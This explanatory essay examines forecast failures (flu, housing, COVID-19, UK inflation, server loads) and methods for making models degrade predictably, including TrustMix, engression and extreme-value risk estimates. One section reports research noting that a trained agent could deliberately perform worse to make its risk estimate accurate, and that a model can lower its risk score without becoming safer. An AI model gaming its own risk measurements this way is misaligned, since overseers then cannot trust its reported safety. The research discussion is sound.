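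Google fitted the model to data from 2003 to 2007. In the 2007–08 season, its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures across nine regions, according to *Monitoring Influenza Activity in the United States*. *Social media* describes the model as initially "97% accurate", which probably refers to this correlation. But correlation only measures whether two series rise and fall together, so it would have been perfect even if every estimate had been twice the true value.

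The years used to train Google Flu Trends contained only seasonal flu. In 2009 a new H1N1 virus spread outside the usual season, and the model did not detect the first wave. That September, Google released a new version that used data from the start of the pandemic (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011, *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*). It tracked the second wave better. In 2012–13 the model instead overestimated the size of the epidemic and put the peak three weeks late, according to *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*. Google then recalibrated it again.

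The usual explanation for the overestimates is that news about flu led healthy people to search for it. This would be a regime change, because the same number of searches would then correspond to fewer ill people. A high search volume would have looked normal for a severe flu season, so a deviation score based on searches might not have raised an alarm. Adding data from the 2009 pandemic had prepared the model for similar pandemics but not for a change in why people searched.

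### Zillow's home purchases

Zillow Offers bought homes from their owners, repaired them and resold them, so the company had to forecast what each home would sell for months later. In November 2021, Zillow announced it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its staff. It had written down the value of its homes by $304 million in the third quarter because it had paid more for them than it now expected to receive. It expected to lose another $240–265 million in the fourth. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said home prices had proved far less predictable than the company had anticipated.

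Suppose a company expects homes worth $400,000 to gain 6% in six months, and pays $415,000 for each. If prices rise by only 1%, it sells them for $404,000 and loses $11,000 per home before other costs. Buying more homes doesn't average this error out, because a market slowdown affects all of them. With 5,000 homes, the loss is $55 million.

Owners also choose which offers to accept. If a model overvalues half of all homes by $20,000 and undervalues the other half by the same amount, its average error is zero. But owners who know their home's value will mostly accept offers that are too high, so the company buys mostly homes it overvalued. A test of the model on all homes would not reveal this problem.

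### COVID-19 case forecasts

From July 2020, universities, companies and other groups sent weekly forecasts of reported cases to the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub. The Hub combined them into an ensemble by taking the median of the submitted values at each quantile, and the CDC posted the results on its website. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 9.7 million of the forecasts, made by 26 models for one to four weeks ahead.

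Only one COVID-19 forecasting model had 95% intervals that contained at least 90% of outcomes at the national, state and county levels. The lowest coverage, meaning the share of outcomes inside the intervals, was 23%. Coverage fell below 50% in the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves. The best-calibrated model, LNQ-ens1, stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, so its record doesn't include the Delta and Omicron waves.

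Most teams forecast too few cases while cases were rising and too many while cases were falling. Teams most often forecast an increase for weeks when the wave was already at its peak. A user who knew which phase the epidemic was in could therefore have known the likely direction of the error, but the phase was uncertain at the time.

The Hub also published a baseline that repeated the latest weekly count, with intervals based on how far such forecasts had missed before. At the state level, only 7 of 22 models beat it overall. It beat most teams during rises and falls as well, even though it always forecast no change, because its intervals were wider. The researchers scored forecasts with the weighted interval score, a proper scoring rule. For a 95% interval, the penalty is proportional to the interval's width plus 40 times any distance by which the outcome falls outside it. Suppose cases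 rise from 10,000 to 30,000:

- A team that forecast 12,000 to 18,000 gets 6,000 + 40 × 12,000 = 486,000.
- A baseline with a range of 0 to 32,000 gets 32,000.

The second forecast is nearly useless for planning hospital beds, but it makes no false claim to precision.

*Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* reports that human forecasters, like a Forecast Hub ensemble of models, overshot the July 2021 peak and then forecast far too many cases for three weeks. The 90% intervals of both contained about 69% of outcomes. When people instead forecast the transmission rate and a model calculated cases from it, the intervals contained 62%.

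Forecasts of US deaths were more reliable than forecasts of cases, probably because reported cases gave advance warning of deaths, while case forecasters had no equally clear early signal. In the last forecasts that the CDC posted, in December 2021, case counts in most locations fell outside the 95% intervals at every horizon. *Synthetic method of analogues for emerging infectious disease forecasting* reports that a later method came close to the intended coverage on US data from the Hub, though its intervals were slightly too narrow at the 80% level and above. That test was retrospective, so the method's developers could have known how earlier forecasts had failed.

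### The Bank of England's inflation forecasts

The Bank of England aims to keep inflation at 2% and publishes new forecasts every quarter. As inflation rose, it kept raising its forecast of the peak. Cebr (2022), an economics consultancy, lists forecasts of 2.1% in February 2021, 2.3% in May, 4.0% in August and 7¼% in February 2022. Cebr lists the forecast made in November 2021 as 4.3%, but the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report November 2021* (2021) forecast a peak of around 5%, and 4½% for November. Inflation that month was 5.1%, according to the governor's letter to the government in December (Bank of England, 2021).

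UK inflation reached 11.1% in late 2022, more than 8 points above forecasts made in mid-2021. The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) attributes about half of this error to later rises in energy prices, and most of the rest to other global factors. These factors don't fully explain why inflation stayed high for longer than the Bank forecast. Higher prices may have led to higher wages, which raised prices again, and firms may have changed how they set prices.

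The Bank had asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, compares its typical errors (root mean squared errors) with those of others. These are the figures for inflation one year ahead, in percentage points:

| Forecaster | 2015–19 | April 2021 to September 2023 |
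|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | 0.64 | 4.60 |
| Average of outside forecasters of UK inflation | 0.62 | 4.67 |
| European Central Bank | 0.67 | 4.99 |
| Bank of Canada | 0.41 | 3.07 |

The errors of the Bank and the outside forecasters had a correlation of 0.97, so comparing the two forecasts would have given almost no warning. In *Forecasting for monetary policy*, Coroneo (2025) found that the Bank's inflation forecasts significantly outperformed common statistical benchmarks despite the recent errors, so simple models were not a better fallback for inflation.

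The evidence on other variables conflicts. The Bank of England concluded that none of the alternatives it considered would have beaten its forecasts over the past decade. But two of its economists, Kanngiesser and Willems, found in *Forecast accuracy and efficiency at the Bank of England* (2024) that simple models beat the Bank's forecasts of real wages, unemployment and economic growth. The two evaluations cover different periods and measure wages differently.

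The Bank showed its uncertainty in fan charts, which surround the central forecast with shaded bands. Staff based the bands' width on forecast errors since 2004, with less weight on those from 2020, and the Monetary Policy Committee could then change the width or tilt the bands. If errors follow a bell curve, a 90% band would need a standard deviation of almost 5 points to reach 11.1%, which was 8 points above the central forecast. That is more than seven times the typical one-year error of 2015–19, so the bands almost certainly did not extend that far.

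Bernanke recommended replacing the fan charts with a discussion of risks and alternative scenarios, partly because the committee's adjustments had little quantitative basis. Coroneo would keep probabilistic forecasts alongside scenarios, because a few scenarios can leave out an important risk. In this case, a scenario would have helped only if someone had considered an energy shock that large.

The harm from the forecast errors is hard to estimate. The Bank might have raised interest rates sooner with a better forecast, but it could not have prevented the rise in energy prices. All the central banks Bernanke compared started raising rates in late 2021 or early 2022, and he considers all of them slow in hindsight.

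Critics have also blamed the Bank's assumptions about inflation expectations. Economics Observatory's *Why did the Bank of England need a review* suggests that the Bank treated the rise in inflation as temporary because it relied too heavily on expectations staying "anchored", meaning that households and firms would keep expecting inflation near the target. Bernanke likewise recommends models that do not assume long-term expectations always stay anchored.

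### How a policy can invalidate its own forecast

People's expectations depend partly on what they think the central bank will do. In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that this undermines forecasts of a new policy's effects, an argument now called the Lucas critique. Economists base these forecasts on how people behaved under the old policy, but people adapt to the new one, so the estimated relation changes.

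His argument applies to the relation between inflation and unemployment. Suppose that unemployment falls only when inflation is higher than people expected:

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

In a hypothetical economy, the central bank keeps inflation between 1% and 3% for twenty years, and people expect 2%. An economist finds that each extra point of inflation in this period goes with half a point less unemployment. The government asks what would happen if the bank aimed for 6% inflation. The fitted line predicts that unemployment falls from 5% to 3% (5 − 0.5 × 4), which may be right at first. But once people expect 6%, inflation no longer surprises them and unemployment returns to 5%.

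An inflation rate of 6% is outside the range of the data, but the model can fail in the same way at rates inside that range. If the bank promises 3% inflation every year and keeps its promise, the fitted line forecasts 4.5% unemployment, but unemployment is 5% because people come to expect 3% inflation. A deviation score would give no warning, as with the 33 °C day after households install air conditioning. An economist who understood how people adapt would at least know that the forecast was too low.

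Many economists now build models from assumptions about how households and firms make decisions. These ways of deciding should change less when policy changes. The Bank's main model, COMPASS, is of this kind. The Bank compared its published forecasts with alternatives, including those from COMPASS, which would not have done better. Models of this kind can still fail if their assumptions about people's expectations are wrong.

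The Bank's published forecasts assume that interest rates will follow the path implied by financial markets. Bernanke points out that if the committee's decision surprises the markets, that path changes and the forecast is immediately out of date.

Epidemics raise the same difficulty. If rising cases lead a government to close restaurants, or people to stay at home, that response changes the relation between this week's cases and next week's. Only three of the 26 US models assumed that behaviour would change during the forecast period. But the Lucas critique doesn't explain all four examples. The jump in energy prices, for instance, was not a response to the Bank's policy.

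### Model failures and misused forecasts

A forecast can miss even if the model behind it is sound. Bernanke gives three examples in which the Bank's published forecast rested on assumptions that few people believed:

- In February 2021 it forecast high unemployment, on the assumption that the government would stop subsidising the wages of furloughed workers. Most people expected the scheme to continue, and it did.
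- In August 2022 it forecast high inflation and a long recession, on the assumption that the government would do nothing about household energy bills.
- In November 2022 it forecast another long recession, largely because financial markets implied higher interest rates than the committee probably expected.

The Bank took its assumptions from official announcements and market prices so that it would not have to predict government policy or its own decisions. Its models may have calculated the consequences of these assumptions correctly, but the public could easily mistake the results for what the Bank expected to happen.

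Rerunning an old forecast with the correct values for its assumptions can separate the two kinds of error. Any error that remains comes from the model, from people's adjustments to it, or from other shocks. The Bank did this for energy prices to reach its estimate of about half. The repeated underestimates after 2022 are stronger evidence of a faulty model. Kanngiesser and Willems found that the Bank's forecasts had tended to underestimate how much real wage growth raises inflation.

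This distinction matters little, however, to someone planning a household budget, because a correct model given the wrong energy price still produces the wrong inflation forecast.

If the news explanation is right, Google's error in 2012–13 was a model failure, because searches no longer indicated what they had in the training data. The COVID-19 forecasts also failed by their own standard, since their 95% intervals missed half the time. The CDC still used these forecasts fairly well, because it checked their coverage as outcomes arrived and withdrew them after repeated failures.

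Zillow's losses probably had two causes. Its forecasts of resale prices were too high, and the company chose to risk hundreds of millions of dollars on forecasts whose errors would affect many homes at once. The size of the write-down alone doesn't show how much each cause contributed.

### Sixteen series that nobody chose for their failures

These four cases are famous because the forecasts failed. *Prepared for the Unknown* (Poenaru-Olaru, van 't Hof and colleagues, 2025) studied forecasts at the bank ING that were not known for failing. ING needs to know how much computing capacity its servers will use over the next two weeks. The researchers used 16 series of processor and memory use on eight machines, covering about nine months of 2023. They trained a separate tree-based model for each series on the first eight weeks of data and used the next two weeks to choose its settings.

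To find out how the models aged, the researchers left one version of each unchanged for the rest of the period. They divided its average error by the average change in the series from one hour to the next, so that they could compare series of different sizes. Going by their descriptions, the 16 series fall into three groups:

| Error of the unchanged model | Series |
|---|---|
| Grew gradually | 5, all for memory |
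| Jumped at some point | 5, of which 2 for processors and 3 for memory |
| Stayed roughly level | 6, all for processors |

On one machine, the forecast error for processor use rose sharply in the first weeks and then fell, apparently because usage had returned to its old pattern. Only the five cases where performance declined gradually resemble graceful degradation, and even those models had no known fallback towards which their performance declined.

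The researchers also compared monthly retraining with retraining only after a detector raised an alarm. The detector responded to changes in statistical features of a series, such as its variance and the correlation between successive values. Retraining only after alarms reduced the number of retrainings by half to two thirds. Forecasts were more accurate than with monthly retraining for seven series, less accurate for eight and equally accurate for one. Most differences were small, but the average error was 19% higher for one memory series with short, sudden changes. The detector stops working after each alarm until it has collected enough new data, and it may have missed further changes during that time.

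### What the selected cases leave out

The error grew or jumped in 10 of the 16 series, or 63%. If the series were a random sample of independent cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 85%. The real uncertainty is greater, because each machine supplied two series and on two machines both jumped. All the data come from one bank, and a model trained on eight weeks of data may lose accuracy faster than one trained on several years.

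The famous cases can't provide even a rough failure rate, because they don't show how many organisations relied on similar models. Ten public failures in a decade would be a 10% failure rate among 100 organisations, but 0.1% among 10,000. Smaller failures are also missing, because a shop that orders too many coats rarely makes that public. Models that coped well with new conditions are missing too, so these cases can't show which type of model fails most often.

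The COVID-19 and Bank of England records are more useful than the other two because they include good forecasts as well as bad ones. The Hub kept forecasts from every phase of the epidemic, and researchers found that coverage was highest when cases were low. The Bank's record includes both the 0.64-point errors of 2015–19 and the 4.60-point errors that followed. But there has been only one inflation surge of this size since the Bank gained control of interest rates in 1997, which is too few to estimate how often such surges occur or how large the forecast errors will be in the next one.

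## Can a model be built to fail in a chosen way?

A designer can decide beforehand what a model will do with unfamiliar inputs, whereas Zillow stopped buying homes and the CDC withdrew its case forecasts only after their forecasts had failed. A normalisation layer can keep a network's forecasts bounded, and well-chosen rewards can make it abstain. Unlike either of these, TrustMix, a method by Ziomek and colleagues, lets the user specify the forecast to fall back on.

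### Mixing a forecast with a fallback

TrustMix leaves the trained model unchanged and adjusts its forecasts in three steps:

1. It computes a deviation score D(x). By default this is the Mahalanobis distance, calculated from features inside the network.
2. It turns the score into a weight, T(x) = 1 / (1 + e^g(D(x))). Here g is a small network whose output cannot fall as D rises, so T cannot rise, and it approaches zero for very large scores.
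3. It gives the model's forecast distribution the weight T and the fallback distribution the weight 1 − T.

If the model's forecast has mean m and variance s², and the fallback has mean m₀ and variance s₀², the combined forecast has

mean = T·m + (1 − T)·m₀

variance = T·s² + (1 − T)·s₀² + T(1 − T)(m − m₀)²

The last term grows with the disagreement between the two forecasts. In the earlier example, outcomes follow x² up to x = 10, and a network forecasts 200 at x = 15. Suppose the network's standard deviation is 10, and the fallback is the average training outcome, 33, with a standard deviation of 30. With T = 0.5, the combined mean is 116.5 and the variance is 50 + 450 + 6,972, which gives a standard deviation of 86. Without the disagreement term, the standard deviation would be 22.

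The true value at x = 15 is 225 if the curve continues, 100 if it levels off and 30 if it falls back. All three values are within 1.3 standard deviations of the combined forecast, whereas 30 is 17 standard deviations from the network's own forecast. But if the curve continues, the combined point forecast is off by 108, compared with 25 for the network's.

The error bar is widest when T is in the middle of its range. Once T is close to zero, only the fallback's standard deviation of 30 remains, so the error bar does not keep widening with distance.

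### Learning the weight without unfamiliar examples

TrustMix fits g, along with a factor that rescales the model's error bars, by maximizing the likelihood of the outcomes in a set of familiar cases held out from training. Some of these cases are still more unusual than others, and if the model does worse on them, TrustMix can raise the likelihood by lowering T as the score rises.

Ziomek and colleagues tested this explanation by deleting some of the held-out cases. Deleting those with the highest deviation scores usually hurt performance on unfamiliar data much more than deleting the same number at random. So the method depends on having some moderately unusual cases in the held-out set.

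The rate at which T falls is therefore itself an extrapolation. The electricity utility would have to learn from days near 35 °C how far to trust its model at 45 °C. If the straight line's errors are no larger at 35 °C than at 28 °C, the held-out days give no reason to lower T. The design guarantees only that T never rises as the score increases and eventually approaches zero, so at 45 °C T could be 0.2 or 0.9.

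### How well TrustMix worked

The table below compares TrustMix with the unmodified model and with a simpler method that uses the same deviation score to widen the error bars but leaves the forecast itself unchanged. The figures are median logarithmic penalties, so lower is better. A penalty lower by 0.1 means that the forecast assigned about 10% more probability density to the outcomes.

| Test | Familiar data: unmodified | Familiar data: TrustMix | Unfamiliar data: unmodified | Unfamiliar data: wider error bars | Unfamiliar data: TrustMix |
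|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial function with ten inputs | – | – | 18.99 | 2.18 | 1.44 |
| Age from photographs, then distorted photographs | 0.39 | 0.34 | 8.36 | 2.12 | 1.57 |
| Weather, then new places and seasons | −0.09 | −0.29 | 1.64 | 2.25 | 0.24 |
| Power of a ship's engine, then atypical operation | −0.35 | −0.58 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −0.44 |
| Amazon review scores, then Yelp reviews | 0.66 | 0.63 | 1.72 | 1.50 | 1.47 |

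The artificial function suits TrustMix because the researchers generated it to have the same average and spread everywhere. The default fallback, the mean and spread of the model's predictions on its training data, is therefore almost exactly right. On the reviews, mixing in a fallback added very little to what wider error bars achieved.

The results for coverage are more mixed. On distorted photographs, the unmodified model's 95% intervals contained 60% of outcomes and TrustMix's contained 83%. Widening the error bars gave 85% coverage, but the intervals were almost seven times as wide as TrustMix's. On unfamiliar weather, TrustMix lowered coverage from 89% to 85% because its intervals were about a third narrower than the unmodified model's. The logarithmic penalty can improve while coverage falls, because narrow forecasts that turn out right lower it, and a few enormous misses raise it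 more than many small ones do. A version of the model with dropout and rescaled error bars had almost the same penalty as TrustMix on unfamiliar weather, 0.26, and its intervals contained 93% of outcomes. A utility that sets its reserves from the edge of the interval would probably prefer that version.

TrustMix also works on classifiers. Ziomek and colleagues report that it had the lowest or tied-lowest calibration error under shift in every setting, but their own results for ResNet-152, a large image network, are an exception. On distorted photographs, the network's average gap between confidence and accuracy was 6.9 percentage points with TrustMix and 4.0 without it.

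On familiar data, TrustMix's probabilities were as good as the unmodified model's or better, partly because TrustMix rescales the error bars. But the comparisons for numerical forecasts measure likelihood, coverage and interval width, not the error of the point forecast. Any weight below 1 pulls that forecast towards the average, even on ordinary days.

### When the fallback or the score is wrong

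The default fallback is a poor choice for the 45 °C day, because everyone expects demand to be far above average. In the earlier example, the mixture predicted 3,400 MW for an outcome of 4,300 MW. The engineers could instead centre the fallback on 4,100 MW and put 90% of its probability between 3,800 and 4,400 MW, the range given by the earlier limits on the slope. With T = 0.2, the combined forecast is then 4,100 MW with a standard deviation of about 165 MW, so an outcome of 4,300 MW is 1.2 standard deviations away.

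The researchers tested the value of such knowledge with a second artificial function, whose typical size shrank outside the training range. A fallback with the correct spread scored 0.66, compared with 0.71 for the default. The default did only a little worse, but it was also only slightly wrong. The researchers did not test a function that keeps growing, for which reverting to the average should do much more harm. They acknowledge that a poorly chosen fallback can make forecasts worse under a large shift.

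The default fallback can also be too narrow, because a model's predictions vary less than the outcomes do. If a model explains half the variance of the outcomes, the default standard deviation is only 71% of the outcomes' standard deviation.

TrustMix also fails if the deviation score doesn't indicate when the model is wrong. The rank correlation between the score and the model's penalty was positive in every test but ranged from 0.08 for the ship's engine to 0.49 for photographs of faces. Replacing the Mahalanobis distance with the energy score made no real difference for one image network but raised ResNet-152's calibration error under shift from 6.9 to 10.3 points. A regime change may not raise the score at all, in which case T stays high.

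TrustMix therefore degrades gracefully and, if the user checks T, gives a warning. It doesn't limit the error, and the user can predict the error's direction only if they know whether the outcome will be above or below the fallback, as they would on a record-hot day.

### Learning about the outside from noise

To bound the error, a user must assume something about the relation between inputs and outputs. *Engression* (Shen and Meinshausen, 2023) identifies an assumption under which ordinary data contain information about that relation outside their range.

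Engression assumes that noise is added to the input, Y = g(X + η), whereas most models assume that it is added to the outcome, Y = g(X) + η. Suppose the true input can be up to 2 higher or lower than the recorded x. With g(x) = x², the outcomes recorded at x = 10 range from 8² = 64 to 12² = 144. If the curve levelled off at 100 beyond x = 10, none of them would exceed 100. The analyst could therefore distinguish two curves that would look identical up to x = 10 if the input were exact.

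This works only if the model learns the whole distribution of outcomes, because an average or a single quantile discards the information needed. Engression trains a neural network to turn x and a random number into a possible outcome, using a loss based on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS).

Shen and Meinshausen prove that, with unlimited data, engression recovers g exactly for x up to the edge of the data plus the largest possible noise, which is x = 12 in the example. The proof assumes that the noise is symmetric, that g is smooth and always rises or always falls, and that the outcome has this form. A relation that falls back to 30 after x = 10 would break the second assumption.

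High quantiles become unreliable sooner than the median, so a user who cares most about the upper end of the interval gains the least. If the noise is spread evenly between −2 and 2, the median forecast is correct up to x = 12, but the 90% quantile is correct only up to x = 10.4.

Beyond x = 12, the user needs a limit on the slope as well. If the slope never exceeds 30, two median curves that fit the data equally well can differ by at most 30 × 3 = 90 at x = 15, compared with 30 × 5 = 150 for ordinary regression. This limits the error only if the assumptions hold. The user can partly check them against the data, since noise in the input should spread the outcomes more where the curve is steeper.

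If the noise is actually in the outcome, engression may default to a straight line. Shen and Meinshausen prove this for a quadratic relation observed at only two inputs. With x² observed at 5 and 10, engression would learn the line 15x − 50 and forecast 175 at x = 15, where the true value is 225. An ordinary quadratic regression has no unique answer here, so comparing the two makes engression look better than it should.

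Their tests on real data are more informative. They took 30 pairs of variables from fields such as climate science and public health, trained models on one end of the input's range and tested them on the other, in 590 configurations. This is how often each method's squared error was more than double that of the best method:

| Method | Share of configurations |
|---|---|
| Engression | 3% |
| Neural network trained on absolute error | 9% |
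| Linear regression | 11% |
| Neural network trained on squared error | 25% |
| Quantile regression forest (an ensemble of trees) | 28% |

Nearly every pair appeared in both directions, with each variable used to predict the other. Engression's assumption cannot hold exactly in both directions unless the relation is linear, so the method seems to tolerate some violations. But linear models often came second, which suggests that many of these relations were close to straight lines beyond the training range. Engression's tendency to fall back on a line may explain part of its success.

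Engression appears to lose little accuracy on familiar data. In a test on air pollution, it and an ordinary network fitted the training range about equally well. However, the guaranteed limit on its error in the quadratic case shrinks only with the cube root of the sample size, so halving that limit takes eight times as much data. A standard regression of known form needs four times as much.

*Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) extends the idea to combinations of inputs. It shows that, when the noise is in the inputs, data in which only one input varies at a time can determine the outcome for all combinations of the observed values. This could help when two drugs have been tested separately but never together. The result does not hold if the noise is in the outcome.

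### Passing unfamiliar series to other models

A system can fall back on another trained model without needing a default answer or a formula for the noise. Toure and colleagues divided each Bayesian network's uncertainty on the new series by its uncertainty on familiar data. They used this ratio to choose networks, then weighted the chosen ones in inverse proportion to it. Three networks with ratios of 1.1, 1.5 and 3 would get weights of 48%, 35% and 17%.

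Choosing three networks this way gave slightly narrower intervals than choosing by statistical distance, despite the better coverage reported earlier. Four networks drawn at random from the eight with the lowest ratios had a squared error of 0.379, slightly lower than the 0.390 for the four with the lowest ratios. Four drawn at random from the whole library had an error of 0.509, and their intervals had 81% coverage. The ratio therefore helped exclude unsuitable networks but didn't identify the best of the rest.

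The ratio can serve as a warning, but it stops rising under very large shifts, when a warning matters most. Unless the user adds a cutoff, the method selects some networks even when all of them have high ratios. Three of the seven new datasets were closely related to the library's own sources, such as torque readings under different operating conditions, so the test included some fairly mild shifts. On their own source data, the networks were better calibrated than the alternatives for three of the four sources, but their reconstruction error was higher by an amount that varied with the source.

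### Estimating failures too rare to appear in a test

None of these methods estimates how bad the worst of the next 10,000 forecasts will be. A failure that happens once in 10,000 forecasts will probably not appear in a test of 100 cases, but extreme-value methods try to estimate its size from the largest errors in the test.

Suppose the utility records the size of its error on 99 days. The largest error is 150 MW and the tenth largest is 100 MW, so the utility should expect errors above 150 MW on roughly one day in 100 and above 100 MW on roughly one day in 10. If errors keep growing by 50 MW each time the chance falls by a factor of ten, they should exceed 200 MW on one day in 1,000 and 250 MW on one day in 10,000. In practice, an analyst plots the ten or so largest errors against the logarithm of the chance of exceeding them, fits a straight line, and extends it.

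Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, analyse how this estimate goes wrong when the errors are an AI system's risk scores, which measure how close it came to failing at each task. Chance variation in the highest scores affects every system. The other two sources of error depend on the system:

- The true scores may not follow a straight line. If they rise more slowly than the line, as with a bell curve, the estimate is too high. If they rise faster, it is too low.
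- The sample may lack a rare kind of task with much higher scores. The estimate is then too low, as it would be if the 99 days included no heatwave.

If scores on common tasks can't help predict scores on rare ones, a better line can't solve the second problem. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the system so that the line fits it better.

### Training a system to match the estimate

The paper's main example outside language models is a gridworld, a simple environment in which an agent moves from square to square towards a goal. Most layouts have no traps, but about 0.15% contain many. The risk score is regret, the difference between the reward of the best possible route and the agent's expected reward. A test sample of 96 layouts usually contains no trap layouts, while a deployment of 1,920 contains about three.

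Training repeats these steps:

1. Split a large set of layouts at random into a small test sample and a large simulated deployment.
2. Fit the line to the ten highest scores in the sample and extend it.
3. Compare the line with the highest scores in the simulated deployment.
4. Adjust the agent to reduce the squared difference, while also rewarding it for doing well on ordinary layouts.

An agent could also make the estimate accurate by performing worse, for example by raising its scores on common layouts until the line reaches its scores on rare ones. To prevent this, the researchers block any part of an adjustment that would directly raise a layout's score.

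They compared this with ordinary training for higher reward. They also tried calibrating the estimates with a linear correction learned from the training layouts. These are the results on new layouts:

| | Reduction in squared forecast error | Same, with calibration | Average reward | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | – | 6-fold | – | – |
| Trained for reward | 15-fold | 26-fold | +18% | 38% of original |
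| Trained for accurate estimates | 14-fold | 52-fold | +27% | 29% of original |

Average reward here is measured on the layouts from the agent's original training, so the method did not lower reward on familiar tasks. Smaller regrets alone could explain most of the 14-fold reduction in squared forecast error. If every regret fell to 29% of its old value, that error would fall about 12-fold even if the estimate were just as wrong in proportion. The table therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from making the worst cases easier to predict and how much from making them less bad.

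The two training methods differed more clearly in another gridworld experiment, where the agent's scores came from 16 sampled attempts per layout instead of exact calculation. Training for accurate estimates reduced the squared error 30-fold, compared with 10-fold for reward training. In language models, a version of the method that limits how much scores shrink also improved the estimates, but by much less than the main version.

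Side effects also appeared in the language-model experiments. In a run without the block on raising scores, the estimate became more accurate but the model became riskier. In the first runs on real users' prompts, the models' replies collapsed, both with this method and with ordinary risk reduction. The penalty meant to preserve normal behaviour had acted on the wrong part of the output, and models trained later with a corrected penalty answered normally. Schwarzer and Niekum also warn that a model can learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, so they recommend checking the model with measurements not used in training.

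This training makes failure predictable in the fourth sense, since it gives an estimate of how large the worst failures will be over many cases, but it doesn't identify which layout will cause them. The agent had also trained on trap layouts, and the new layouts were of the same kinds. The utility could train on simulated heatwaves, but it has no real 45 °C days to check the resulting estimate against.

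## Should predictable failure count for more than familiar accuracy?

Suppose the electricity utility has to choose between two demand models. On a familiar day, forecast errors cost it an average of $1,000 with model A and $1,500 with model B. On an unfamiliar day, they cost $100,000 with A and $20,000 with B. Model B could cost less on unfamiliar days even if its errors were no smaller, because the engineers may know that its forecast will be too low and hire reserve power in advance. With model A, they would not discover the error until the blackout.

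If a share p of all days is unfamiliar, the average costs per day are

A: 1 × (1 − p) + 100p = 1 + 99p

B: 1.5 × (1 − p) + 20p = 1.5 + 18.5p

A and B have the same average loss when about 0.6% of days are unfamiliar. If 2% of days are unfamiliar, A's average loss is 2.98 and B's is 1.87. If only 0.1% are, A's is 1.10 and B's is 1.52. The view in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* that predictability should take priority over performance is therefore too general.

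B can be the better choice even if extreme heat is rare. A 45 °C day once in fifty years is about one summer day in 4,600. At that frequency, B is better only if A's failure costs more than about $2.3 million. A long blackout in a large city could cost more than that.

### What an alarm changes

The utility could also keep model A and add an alarm that rings when a day looks unusual. Suppose it catches 80% of unfamiliar days and also rings on 5% of familiar ones. When it rings, the engineers ignore the forecast and buy extra power, which costs 20 on an unfamiliar day and 3 on a familiar one. The average cost is then

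- 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 3 = 1.10 on familiar days
- 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 100 = 36 on unfamiliar days

If 2% of days are unfamiliar, the overall average is about 1.80, slightly below model B's 1.87. But small changes reverse the result. The average rises to 1.96 if the alarm catches only 70% of unfamiliar days, or if the fallback averages 30 instead of 20 on those days. It rises to 1.90 if the alarm goes off on 10% of familiar days.

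Whether an alarm can catch 80% of unfamiliar days depends on what makes them unfamiliar. A temperature limit catches every record-hot day but no regime change. The same alarm would not help model B, because its errors when it fails are already no larger than the fallback's.

### When nobody knows how often conditions will be new

The engineers have to guess p, because their records contain few or no unfamiliar days. They could choose the model with the lower expected cost. Each model's cost is linear in p, so only the average of their guesses matters. Suppose they give a 95% chance that p is 0.1% and a 5% chance that it is 5%. The average is about 0.35%, at which A costs 1.34 and B costs 1.56, so without an alarm they would choose A.

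Minimax regret is a rule that needs no probabilities. The regret of an option is its cost minus the cost of the best option available at the same p. The rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. If the engineers are sure only that p lies between 0% and 5%, the figures are:

| Option | Cost at 0% | Cost at 2% | Cost at 5% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.00 | 2.98 | 5.95 | 3.52 |
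| Model A with the alarm | 1.10 | 1.80 | 2.85 | 0.42 |
| Model B | 1.50 | 1.87 | 2.43 | 0.50 |

Between A and B, minimax regret favours B. The rule gives full weight to the case in which 5% of days are unfamiliar, even though the engineers thought that case unlikely. When A with the alarm is also an option, the rule favours that instead.

That choice depends on where the range ends. If the engineers raise the upper limit from 5% to 6%, the largest regret of A with the alarm becomes 0.58, and the rule picks B. The choice also depends on which other options are on the list. If the utility rules out using model A without the alarm, the cheapest remaining option at 0% costs 1.10. B's largest regret then falls to 0.40, below the 0.42 for A with the alarm, and the rule picks B. Putting model A without the alarm back on the list reverses the decision, although the rule would never choose that option.

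Minimax regret, like the planning method called robust decision making, compares options across many possible futures. It makes most sense when the engineers trust their range but have no basis for probabilities within it. A utility with climate projections and decades of temperature records does have some basis, so it would probably do better to minimise expected cost and use the regrets to see how much it could lose if its probabilities are wrong.

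### When the better forecaster leads to worse decisions

Users usually pick the model with the best forecast score and seldom compare the outcomes of using each model. Boettiger (2022), in *The Forecast Trap*, uses simulated fisheries to show that choosing this way can lead to worse outcomes, even with a proper scoring rule and no overfitting.

In one of his simulations, a manager measures a fish stock each year and sets a catch quota to get the largest harvest over the long run. The stock grows slowly when few fish are left to breed or when there are so many that they compete for food. The best policy is roughly to keep the stock at the size where it grows fastest and catch the surplus.

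The manager chooses between two models of how the stock grows, and neither is the true one. Some invented numbers show how the worse forecaster can lead to the better policy:

| | Growth with a stock of 30 | Growth with a stock of 50 | Stock the manager keeps | Actual yearly catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 8 | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| Model 1 | 16 | 20 | 50 | 10 |
| Model 2 | 9 | 8.5 | 30 | 8 |

Model 1 predicts twice the true growth at both sizes, while model 2 is never wrong by more than 1.5. But model 1 correctly predicts that the stock grows faster at 50 than at 30, and the policy depends only on which size grows faster. A manager who uses model 1 leaves 50 in the water each year and catches whatever is above that, so the exaggerated growth does no harm. A manager who uses model 2 fishes the stock down to 30 and catches less every year.

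In Boettiger's simulation, Model 2 forecast the stock far more accurately than Model 1, with and without fishing, but its policy led to fewer fish and lower revenue. Model 1's policy was almost identical to the policy from the true model.

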